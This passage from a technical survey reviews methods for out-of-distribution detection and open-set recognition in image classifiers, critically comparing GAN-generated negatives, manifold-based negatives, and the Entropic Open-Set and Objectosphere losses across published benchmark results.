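The theory came from a demonstration in two dimensions. The familiar data were two classes, each a Gaussian cloud, inside a square from −50 to 50 on both axes. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the clouds and 100 negatives. When they scattered the negatives over the whole square, the network remained confident in large areas around the clouds. When they drew the same number from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the clouds. Everywhere else, its output was split evenly between the two classes, including in the outer region that contained no negatives.

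Density explains part of this. A hundred points give one per 100 units of area in the large square and one per 16 in the small square. Lee and colleagues expected that enough negatives from the large square would give the same result as those from the small one. Sampling that many is feasible in two dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), too many for random points to fill the space.

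Low confidence spreads beyond the negatives less reliably than the demonstration suggests. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues ran a similar experiment with negatives close around the clouds, and their network was highly confident at many points far away.

Lee and colleagues also tested the uncertainty loss with real images as negatives. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a plain classifier of SVHN house numbers caught about half of the unfamiliar ones. When trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as negatives, the classifier caught at least 99.9% on every test set, including three that had supplied no negatives. But using house numbers as negatives for a CIFAR-10 classifier made it slightly worse at catching LSUN scenes, as the comparison with a reject class showed.

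They concluded that house numbers don't cover the unfamiliar images a CIFAR-10 classifier might meet, and that negatives should lie close to the familiar data. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from this test. CIFAR-10's photographs of frogs and trucks aren't close to house numbers in any obvious sense, yet they were nearly perfect negatives for a house-number classifier. Variety explains the difference better than closeness does. CIFAR-10 contains many kinds of image, so a network can't recognise them all by one simple feature, whereas house numbers are much alike. Hendrycks and colleagues later found that variety was important in real negatives.

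### The adversarial game

To produce negatives near the edge, Lee and colleagues adapted the *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had introduced three years earlier. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. Training pulls the following quantity in opposite directions:

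E_in[ln D(x)] + E_z[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator's updates raise the adversarial objective by moving D towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. The generator's updates lower it by changing the generated images so that the discriminator classifies them as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

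D(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_G(x))

where p_in is the density of the training images and p_G that of the generated ones. If the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly, D is 1/2 everywhere and neither network can improve. A perfect GAN would therefore be useless as a source of negatives, because its images would be familiar ones.

Lee and colleagues added the classifier to the game. Their joint objective is

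min_G max_D min_θ  E_in[−ln p(y|x)] + β E_G[KL(u‖p)] + E_in[ln D(x)] + E_G[ln(1 − D(x))]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and E_G is an average over generated images. The first two terms are the confidence loss, with generated images as the negatives, and the last two are the ordinary GAN objective. Training repeats three updates, each on a small batch:

1. The discriminator takes a step that raises the last two terms.
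2. The generator takes a step that lowers ln(1 − D(G(z))) + β KL(u‖p(y|G(z))).
3. The classifier takes a step that lowers −ln p(y|x) on labelled images plus β KL(u‖p(y|G(z))) on generated ones.

The generator's two loss terms are supposed to balance at the edge of the training data. A trained classifier is confident on familiar images, so the KL term is large for those images and pushes the generator away from them. The discriminator recognises images that look nothing like the training data, so the GAN term pulls the generator back.

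### Where the generator ends up

The classifier and the generator both lower the same KL term, which weakens the method. The classifier lowers it by becoming less certain about the generated images, while the generator lowers it by producing images on which the classifier is already uncertain. The classifier learns little from those images because the gradient of the uncertainty loss, pₖ − 1/K, is close to zero. The most useful negatives would be unfamiliar images that the classifier labels confidently, but the KL term pushes the generator away from them.

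The fox that a CIFAR-10 classifier mistakes for a dog shows how strong this effect can be. Its KL divergence is 2.26, so with β = 1 the generator's loss on it is 2.26 + ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the image is real. An obviously fake image with a uniform classifier output has a loss of 0, because its KL divergence and D are both 0. The fox has the lower loss only if its D is above 90%. With β = 0.1 this threshold drops to 20%, but the classifier then also learns less from each negative.

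Lee and colleagues argue that images far from the data incur a high GAN loss. With the best possible discriminator, though, D is 0 wherever familiar images have no density, so the GAN term is the same in all such regions, near the data or far from it. Any preference for nearby images has to come from the imperfections of a real discriminator, whose output changes smoothly from one region to the next.

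Lee and colleagues showed a generator that produced points around the edge of two Gaussian clouds, while an ordinary GAN produced points inside them. But they used a fixed classifier that they had already trained on negatives spread over a box around the clouds. The classifier had therefore learned the boundary before the generator's training began, from the kind of negatives the generator was supposed to supply. They repeated the experiment with MNIST digits and a classifier already trained with Gaussian noise as the negatives. The generated images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, although some still looked like new digits.

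Vernekar and colleagues trained all three networks together from the start, as the method requires, on two clouds of points. After a lot of tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but clustered along only part of the boundary. The objective doesn't reward covering the whole boundary, so a generator that produces points at only one good spot on it can score as well as one that covers all of it.

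To address this problem, Lee and colleagues tried adding a penalty called the *pull-away term*, which is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of generated images in a batch. It is lowest when the images differ from one another. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the penalty raised the share of LSUN scenes detected from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered the share of house numbers detected from 25.4% to 13.2%. They left the penalty optional.

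### Whether the training must converge

Lee and colleagues write that their algorithm lowers the objective at every step and so "is guaranteed to converge". This argument fails because the discriminator's update is meant to raise the objective. An objective that rises in one update and falls in the next two can keep going up and down forever.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the GAN game to two numbers to show this happening. All the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with slope ψ. The game has one equilibrium, at θ = ψ = 0. In the simplest version, with step size h, the updates are

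ψ ← ψ + hθ, then θ ← θ − hψ

With a step size of h = 0.5 and a start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the generator's output θ moves to 0.75, 0.31, −0.20, −0.67, −0.97 and −1.02 before turning back. It overshoots the correct answer, 0, because the discriminator's slope ψ is steepest just as θ gets there. Smaller steps don't help, because even in the limit of infinitely small ones θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles the equilibrium at a fixed distance. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates went round in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging.

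Goodfellow and colleagues proved that GAN training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates change the generator's distribution directly. Real training changes a network's weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, states that the convergence results don't apply in that case.

The two-number game shows that alternating updates aren't guaranteed to converge in general. It doesn't prove that the networks of Lee and colleagues failed to converge, because it leaves out the classifier, whose KL term also affects the generator. Mescheder and colleagues also proved that certain penalties on the discriminator's gradient make GAN training converge if it starts near the equilibrium, but the joint objective contains no such penalty. Lee and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes through the data.

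### The original results

The main experiment used VGGNet, an image classifier with 13 layers, and a standard convolutional GAN. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images detected when 95% of familiar ones are accepted (100% minus FPR95).

| Known classes | Test set | Plain | Real negatives | GAN negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (used as negatives) | 90.1 |
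| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (used as negatives) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

The modified GAN of Lee and colleagues improved on plain training in all six rows without using any outside images. It beat real negatives only for the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose real negatives were house numbers, though Lee and colleagues emphasise this result. For the SVHN classifier, real negatives from CIFAR-10 did slightly better than the GAN. Negatives from an ordinary GAN sometimes helped too, perhaps because imperfect copies of familiar images fall near the edge by accident, but the modified GAN did better in every case.

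On CIFAR-10, the plain classifier's AUROC on LSUN was only 40.7%, worse than guessing, and the GAN raised it to 75.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues report 89.1% on LSUN for a plain classifier with a newer architecture. The two groups may have prepared the LSUN images differently, but a better network seems to help at least as much as the generated negatives.

Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on SVHN. The method also improved *calibration*, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Lee and colleagues measured this by sorting familiar test images into 20 groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The gap fell from 18.5% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3% to 5.1% on SVHN. A much simpler correction, dividing all the logits by one well-chosen constant, reduced the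 CIFAR-10 gap to 7.1% without any negatives. Combining the two methods reduced it to 6.2%.

All the detection figures are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues tuned each method on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. They tried 126 combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, then reported the best test result for each method. The generator never saw those images, but the figures still measure performance when a developer has a sample of the unfamiliar images in advance. Developers usually lack such a sample, which was the reason for generating negatives.

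### Tests by other groups

Hendrycks and colleagues removed this advantage by running the published code with its default settings and using one trained model for every test set. Their classifier was a Wide ResNet, a newer and more accurate type of network. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real negatives from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their FPR95 uses a reversed convention, so it counts false alarms on familiar images.

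| Known classes | Measure | Plain | With GAN | With GAN, then real negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (lower is better) | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUPR | 51.1% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (lower is better) | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR | 27.4% | 33.0% | 44.7% |

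The GAN helped a little on most measures. On CIFAR-10 it improved the overall ranking but made the hardest unfamiliar images harder to detect, and FPR95 under this convention depends on those images. The real negatives improved every measure much more. Default settings chosen for a different network may have hurt the GAN's results, though a method for unforeseen inputs has to work without samples of them. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try the GAN on larger images or text because GANs of this type couldn't generate either reliably.

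Other groups mostly report worse results. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) tuned every method on Tiny Images and tested it on other datasets. With SVHN as the familiar data, the GAN method had a higher AUROC than a plain classifier on five of six test sets. With CIFAR-10, it was lower on all six, for instance 83.9% against 95.8% on SVHN. The comparison was uneven because the plain classifier was a ResNet with half the error rate of the VGG network used for the GAN method. However, the researchers used VGG because they couldn't adapt the method to a ResNet and still get an acceptable error rate, such as below 30% on SVHN, which counts against the method.

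*Dream the Impossible* (2023), which proposes a rival method, tested the GAN with a ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes. FPR95, now in the usual convention, rose from 48.1% with plain confidence to 85.4% with the GAN, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.5%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 80.2% to 87.4% and accuracy fell by nine points. These figures may understate the method's performance, since researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully, but a loss of eight or nine points of accuracy suggests that training went badly wrong.

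The Wide ResNet result for the GAN method in *VOS* (2022) probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. The paper lists an FPR95 of 37.30% and an AUROC of 89.60% on CIFAR-10. These figures match those of Hendrycks and colleagues even though the test sets differ, so they were probably copied. If so, the FPR95 also follows the wrong convention for the table. With a DenseNet instead, the same table gives the GAN method an AUROC of 54.1%, against 92.5% for plain confidence.

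### Generating confident mistakes

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's updates so that they raise the classifier's confidence on generated images. The classifier is still trained to lower that confidence, so the two networks now have opposing objectives, and the generator moves towards images like the misclassified fox.

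On its own, this change would lead the generator to produce familiar images, since the classifier is confident on those too. Sricharan and Srivastava therefore reversed the GAN term as well. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator correctly classifies its images as generated, so the two networks are trained towards the same goal. The generator learns to produce images that the classifier labels confidently but the discriminator can distinguish from the training data. Training then lowers the classifier's confidence on these images, so the generator has to produce new ones.

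The classifier minimizes KL(u‖p), which strongly penalizes confident mistakes, while the generator maximizes KL(p‖u) because it has an upper limit. A generator could increase KL(u‖p) indefinitely by driving the probability of a single class towards zero.

In the first experiment, the familiar data were handwritten characters in 47 classes and the unfamiliar data were Fashion-MNIST, small grey images of clothes. Lee and colleagues' generator produced what looked like complete characters, while the new one produced sharp fragments, which a classifier trained only on whole characters could plausibly mishandle. A classifier trained with these fragments as negatives detected unfamiliar images almost as well as one trained with Fashion-MNIST images as negatives. In the second experiment, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, average AUROC on house numbers, ImageNet and LSUN was about 12% higher with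 the new generator than with the original GAN.

Those test sets all differ plainly from CIFAR-10. The reversed GAN term also does nothing to keep the generator's samples near the data. Sricharan and Srivastava consider this an advantage because their negatives can come from a much larger space. It may be one for far OOD inputs, but they didn't test whether it helps with near ones, such as CIFAR-100 images. Later methods also use the classifier to guide generation. For example, *GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier's OOD scores to steer a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step.

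### Covering the whole boundary

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) builds negatives directly around the training images instead of using adversarial training. The method starts from the *manifold hypothesis*, which holds that real images lie on a thin, curved surface inside the space of all possible images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but most settings of those pixels look like static. Making a handwritten 3 wider or more slanted moves it along the surface, while switching on random background pixels moves it off.

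Data on such a surface have two kinds of boundary. For example, a point can be off a sheet of paper by being above it, or by being level with it but past its edge. Vernekar and colleagues generate negatives of both kinds with a conditional variational autoencoder. One network compresses an image into a short code and another rebuilds the image from that code, with the image's class as an extra input. For MNIST, the code is eight numbers long.

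The *off-manifold* negatives come from stepping away from the surface at right angles:

1. Encode a training image x as its code z.
2. Compute how each of the 784 rebuilt pixels changes as each of the eight code numbers changes. The result is a table of 784 rows and 8 columns, the Jacobian J of the decoder.
3. The eight columns of J are the directions that run along the surface at x. Find the directions at right angles to all of them, which form the null space of Jᵀ. There are 784 − 8 = 776 independent ones.
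4. Pick a random unit vector v from that space and add it to the image, multiplied by a random length between 0.1 and 1.

Most of the resulting changes are to the background, because real digits hardly vary there. Since every training image can be a starting point, these negatives surround the data, unlike the GAN's. Covering all 776 directions at each image would take a huge number of negatives, but Vernekar and colleagues found that a few per image were enough.

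The *on-manifold* negatives come from the codes. For each class, Vernekar and colleagues fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the codes of the training images. They measure distance from the mean in units of the spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance) and find the distance r that contains 95% of the codes. Then they sample codes evenly from the surface

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = r²

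and decode them into images. These negatives have distorted strokes instead of a disturbed background. By construction, about one in twenty training images lies farther out than they do, so some of the negatives may be acceptable digits.

The classifier learns both kinds of negative as a reject class. The following FPR95 figures, in percent and in the usual convention, compare it with plain confidence and with the GAN method of Lee and colleagues:

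| Known classes | Unknown images | Plain | GAN | Both kinds of negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |

The GAN beat the plain classifier in only one of these four rows. The new negatives greatly improved the results in three rows and made the fourth worse. Accuracy on the known classes fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

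The result for letters is suspiciously good. A handwritten O can look just like a zero, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues removed such characters from one of their test sets. If all 26 letters are about equally common, O makes up 3.8% of the images, so a detector that accepts 1.6% of letters must reject most of the O's. It is probably detecting some difference between the two datasets, such as the thickness or smoothing of the strokes. Off-manifold negatives would make a classifier sensitive to such small differences.

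In the last row, all the digits come from the same dataset, so that shortcut is unavailable, and the method does worse than a plain classifier. This may be because distorted versions of the digits 0 to 4 don't resemble a 7. The method does well on the Fashion-MNIST split, which also uses a single dataset, but there the known classes are clothes and most of the unknown ones are shoes and bags. The exception is shirts, which make up a fifth of the unknown images. The FPR95 of 19.7% is about what a detector would get if it accepted the shirts and rejected nearly all the other unknown images.

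The comparison with the GAN also changes both the negatives and the training method, since the GAN classifier used the uncertainty loss and the new one used a reject class. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found only small average differences between the two training methods when the negatives were the same, so most of the gap probably comes from the negatives. Vernekar and colleagues gave the new method some help by trying two scores, the reject probability and the largest known-class probability, and reporting the better one. The largest known-class probability was better only for the MNIST 0–4 classifier. They tested only small greyscale images and left colour datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for later work.

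## Entropy losses for open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, Dhamija and colleagues arrived at the uncertainty loss by starting from object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. Most detectors put everything that isn't an object of interest into one reject class, the "background". This forces the network to gather all unfamiliar inputs in one region of its feature space, even those that resemble a known class. They proposed two losses that use real negatives without a reject class. The first trains the network to spread its output evenly across the known classes when it sees a negative, and the second also controls the size of the network's internal features.

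### The Entropic Open-Set loss

For a single image, the Entropic Open-Set loss is

- −ln pₖ if the image has the label k
- −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ if the image is a negative

The second line is KL(u‖p) + ln K, so this loss is equivalent to the uncertainty loss. Dhamija and colleagues note that it isn't exactly entropy, despite its name.

The only practical difference from Outlier Exposure is that every image has the same weight, so β is in effect the number of negatives per labelled image. Adding negatives therefore also makes the classifier less confident.

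### Short feature vectors

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from a list of numbers F, the *feature vector*. If the layer adds no constant (no *bias*) to the logits, the logit for class k is

zₖ = Wₖ · F = ‖Wₖ‖ ‖F‖ cos αₖ

where Wₖ is the class's list of weights and αₖ the angle between Wₖ and F. When F is all zeros, so is every logit, and each class gets a probability of 1/K. A zero feature vector therefore minimises the loss on a negative, which is the first theorem of Dhamija and colleagues. With biases the logits would equal the biases, and the output could be uneven.

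The theorem doesn't say that training will reach zero, but the gradient shows why it moves that way. With respect to the features, the gradient of the loss is Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K) Wₖ. Its product with F is

Σₖ pₖ zₖ − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

which is the average of the logits weighted by their probabilities, minus their plain average. Larger logits have larger probabilities, so the difference is positive unless all the logits are equal. A small step against the gradient therefore shortens F as long as the logits differ, and the pull stops once they are equal.

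The logits can be equal even when the feature vector F is long. Suppose a classifier of dogs and cats has three features, with weights (1, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 1, 0) for cat. A negative with features (7, 3, 50) has logits of 7 and 3, so dog gets 98%. Training moves the features to (5, 5, 50), where both classes get 50%, and leaves the third feature alone because neither logit depends on it. The length of F barely changes, from 50.6 to 50.5. This minimum is also fragile, since a similar image with features (6, 4, 50) would get 88% for dog.

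Making all K logits equal imposes K − 1 conditions on the feature vector F. With ten classes and 1,024 features, F can still have any length along at least 1,015 independent directions. If there are only two features, F normally has to be zero.

### The Objectosphere loss

To remove the other minima, the *Objectosphere loss* adds a penalty on the length of F to the Entropic Open-Set loss:

- λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a labelled image
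- λ · ‖F‖² for a negative

The penalty applies to labelled images whose feature vectors are shorter than ξ, and to negatives whose feature vectors have any length above zero. A zero vector is now the only minimum for a negative, because it alone minimises both parts of the loss. The drawback is that there are two more settings to choose, λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the negative classes and testing the settings on the other half.

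They also propose a new score, the confidence multiplied by the feature vector's length, ‖F‖. If a dog and a fox both get 95% confidence, but their feature vectors have lengths 60 and 5, the scores are 57 and 4.75.

In principle, the length of the feature vector can separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones, which confidence alone can't do. A classifier that sorts euro coins by issuing country gives even probabilities to both the common side of a coin and a poker chip. But the coin is a labelled image, so the Objectosphere loss pushes its feature vector out to length ξ while pulling the chip's to zero. This requires a direction in which a long feature vector gives equal logits, and a network with many more features than classes has many such directions.

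*Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) argues that pulling every negative to the same point makes individual unknown classes hard to tell apart. This is a problem if the system must later learn new classes, for example if a hospital wants to find a new disease among its rejected scans.

### Digits, letters and photographs

The first experiment used MNIST digits as the known classes, handwritten Latin letters as negatives, and a small network with only two features, so that its feature space could be plotted. These are the correct classification rates, in percent, when the system accepts 1% of the unknown images:

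| Unknown images | Plain softmax | Reject class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| NotMNIST | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

The Devanagari result is the most impressive, because none of the negatives came from that script. The plain classifier's score rises from 7.8% to 90.1% if the system may accept 10% of the characters, so its low score came from a minority of characters with extremely high confidence. NotMNIST is a weaker test of unknown classes, because it consists of the letters A to J in printed fonts, and the negatives included handwritten versions of the same letters.

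The Objectosphere loss added almost nothing here, as one would expect with two features. Dhamija and colleagues report that with some random starting weights the entropic loss did as well or better. The feature vectors show the same thing:

| Training | Length, known | Length, unknown | Entropy, known | Entropy, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entropic | 50.1 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.98 |
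| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 2.03 |

Even the plain classifier produced feature vectors three times as long for digits as for unknown images. This observation led to the method. The entropic loss, which does not penalise length, raised the ratio to 33, and the Objectosphere loss raised it to 35. Both losses brought average entropy on unknown images close to its maximum of 2.30.

The choice of negatives mattered a great deal. Training with letters protected the digit classifier against CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. Letters are made of the same pen strokes as digits, so the network has to learn the shapes of digits to tell them apart. It can recognise a photograph by its texture or grey background, neither of which helps with a letter. Photographs were also easier to reject, since the plain classifier already did well on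 them.

Lee and colleagues had found that CIFAR photographs were nearly perfect negatives for a house-number classifier. But apart from random noise, the unfamiliar images in their tests were also photographs of objects and scenes, so they never tested the difficult direction.

### CIFAR-10 and house numbers

The second experiment used a larger network, a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, to classify CIFAR-10. Half of CIFAR-100's broad categories supplied the negatives, and the other half served as unknown classes, along with SVHN house numbers. The figures are again correct classification rates at 1% false acceptance:

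| Unknown images | Plain softmax | Reject class | Entropic | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, confidence × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100, other half | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 43.3 |

The entropic loss did worse on house numbers than training without negatives did. The negatives were photographs of animals, plants and objects, so the loss did not constrain the network's output on digits, and the network could still give them long feature vectors. More varied negatives might have prevented this, since the same loss worked well on house numbers when Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as the negatives.

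Multiplying confidence by feature length helped on both test sets, but the comparison favours the new method because Dhamija and colleagues didn't try the multiplied score on the plain classifier. That classifier's features were already shorter for unknown images in the digit experiment, so some of the gain may come from the score rather than the training. The paper also lists the multiplied score only where it beat confidence alone, which leaves out the whole digit experiment.

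A test on chemical data favoured the length penalty more clearly. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) identifies substances from the light they scatter. With thresholds set to reject every unknown spectrum, the network left 2.37% of known spectra undecided after entropic training and 0.26% after Objectosphere training. *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) combines the Objectosphere loss with four others to label laser scans, and *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) uses it to separate "mission targets" from other objects that a recognition system might confuse with them.

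Object detection motivated the losses, but the original paper (NIPS 2018) never tested them inside a real object detector, even though a conference reviewer asked for that experiment.

### Three tests built from ImageNet

Small datasets make it hard to control how similar the negatives and the unknown classes are to the known ones. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, addressed this by dividing up ImageNet's classes with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. They defined three tests:

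| Test | Known classes | Negatives | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other animals, such as foxes and bears | 166 non-animals, such as food and vehicles |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 toy dogs and other animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 from similar groups | 164 from similar groups |

P1 is easy for detection and hard for classification, while P3 is the reverse. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, then measured performance separately on new images of the negative classes and on classes absent from training. With a confidence threshold that accepts 10% of the images to be rejected, the correct classification rates were:

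| Test | Images to reject | Plain softmax | Reject class | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | negative classes | 44.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 |
| P1 | unknown classes | 55.0 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| P2 | negative classes | 33.9 | 46.8 | 60.6 |
| P2 | unknown classes | 44.0 | 39.7 | 47.6 |
| P3 | negative classes | 43.3 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| P3 | unknown classes | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

The entropic loss beat plain training by 22 to 27 points on the classes that had supplied negatives, but by only 12 points in P1, 4 in P2 and 3 in P3 on truly unknown classes. Most of what the network learned about rejection therefore applied only to the kinds of image it had seen. A developer who knows which irrelevant images to expect should train on them, but the benefit for other images is much smaller.

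Even the gain in P1 can be roughly matched without the entropic loss. When Bisgin and colleagues ranked images by the largest logit instead of confidence, the plain classifier reached 65.6% on P1's unknown classes and 50.1% on P2's, about as good as the entropic loss with confidence. It stayed behind only in P3, at 51.9%.

Palechor and colleagues found that stopping training early also helped. In P1, the plain classifier's correct classification rate at 1% false acceptance was 54.3% after 20 passes through the data, compared with 32.6% after 120. The entropic classifier reached 53.5% at its own best stopping point. The researchers still used negatives to choose when to stop. In P2, early stopping made the plain classifier worse.

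Bisgin and colleagues conclude that a reject class is inferior to the entropic loss throughout, but they weighted the negatives very differently in the two methods. For the reject class, they scaled the loss so that every class counted equally, which gave the negatives in P1 less than 1% of the total weight (1/117). For the entropic loss, they weighted every image equally, and 37% of the training images in P1 were negatives. They mention this difference and suggest trying weights in between.

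### The reject class without the handicap

A test from November 2026 reverses the ranking. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained new networks on the same three tests, using an ordinary unscaled loss for the reject class and Outlier Exposure with β = 0.5 as the entropic loss. They combined each way of training with several scores, including GHOST, which divides the largest logit by the distance between the image's features and the average features of the predicted class. Unlike confidence, GHOST is sensitive to feature length. The table gives the area under the open-set classification rate curve, in percent, for the unknown classes:

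| Test | Score | Plain softmax | Reject class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | confidence | 75.6 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| P1 | GHOST | 77.1 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| P2 | confidence | 64.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| P2 | GHOST | 69.1 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| P3 | confidence | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| P3 | GHOST | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 78.3 |

With GHOST, the reject class scored best in all three tests, and both entropy losses did worse than training without negatives in P2 and P3. The gaps in P1 and P3 are small, and each ImageNet figure comes from a single training run. The gap in P2 is stronger evidence because it is at least four points, and a transformer, a different type of network, showed a similar pattern there.

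This did not show up on small datasets. On a CIFAR split with four known classes and 50 unknown ones, all three ways of using negatives raised the area under the curve from 90.4% to about 96%. The negatives there look little like the known classes, so almost any method can use them.

Van den Bergh and colleagues blame what they call *magnitude collapse*. When negatives closely resemble a known class, the entropy losses shorten the features of that class too, and a score that depends on feature length then rejects its images. A reject class avoids this because it trains the network to classify negatives confidently as well. For one of P3's 152 outputs to have a probability of 99%, its logit must exceed the others by about 9.6 if the others are all equal, and logit gaps grow in proportion to feature length.

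The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In P3, the average feature length of a class accounted for up to 38% of the variation in how often the system classified that class correctly. On the CIFAR splits, it accounted for up to 80%, even though the losses did well there. Those splits have only four known classes, so the higher figure may mean little.

Researchers haven't settled whether longer features should count as evidence that an image is known or unknown. PostMax, a score published in 2024, divides the logits by feature length because its designers found longer features for unknown images than for known ones on large datasets. Dhamija and colleagues saw the opposite with digits. PostMax gave the best result in P3, 79.7% with a reject class, but lowered the Objectosphere classifier's result from 78.1% to 76.9%. Multiplying by length instead didn't fix the entropy losses on the large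 tests.

To look at the collapse more closely, van den Bergh and colleagues returned to handwriting, with digits as known classes and the letters a to m as negatives. A handwritten i or l can look exactly like a 1, and a g much like a 9. These are the shares of each digit that the system accepted and named correctly, from the worst to the best of five scores:

| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|
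| Plain softmax | 94.1–97.6% | 89.5–91.9% |
| Reject class | 67.0–94.8% | 92.4–95.6% |
| Entropic | 65.7–86.6% | 94.2–97.2% |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7% | 93.6–95.3% |

The entropy losses clearly hurt the digit 1, but they improved the digit 9, which the collapse should also have damaged. With its worst score, the reject class also lost many 1s. Some 1s will be lost whatever the features look like. If a vertical stroke is equally likely to be a 1 or a negative, the ideal confidence that it is a 1 is 55% with the entropic loss and 50% with a reject class. Both methods then have to reject many real 1s to keep out the letters.

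## Generating unknown classes for open-set recognition

Those experiments used real images of letters and real photographs as negatives. Other open-set researchers followed a stricter rule, using only data from the known classes for training, and tried to generate unknown classes from it. For a digit classifier, a good negative of this kind would be a plausible character that isn't a digit.

The main methods differ in how they use generated negatives. Generative OpenMax and counterfactual image generation both train a reject class on them. Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning trains the classifier to be uncertain on them by raising the entropy of its output. OpenGAN leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate binary detector.

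### Mixing class codes

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, believed they were the first to use a GAN for open-set recognition. They assumed that unknown classes share properties with the known ones. For example, a system trained on English or Chinese characters will probably be given other characters rather than colour photographs.

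Ge and colleagues use a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class code as well as random numbers. With the digits 2 to 7 as known classes, the code for a 2 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Blending class codes might give a new character, because the code is separate from properties such as slant, whereas blending the pixels of two bird photographs doesn't give a realistic third bird. To blend the codes, they draw all but one of the entries at random, for instance from a normal distribution, and set the last so that the entries add up to 1, as in (0.7, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, −0.2).

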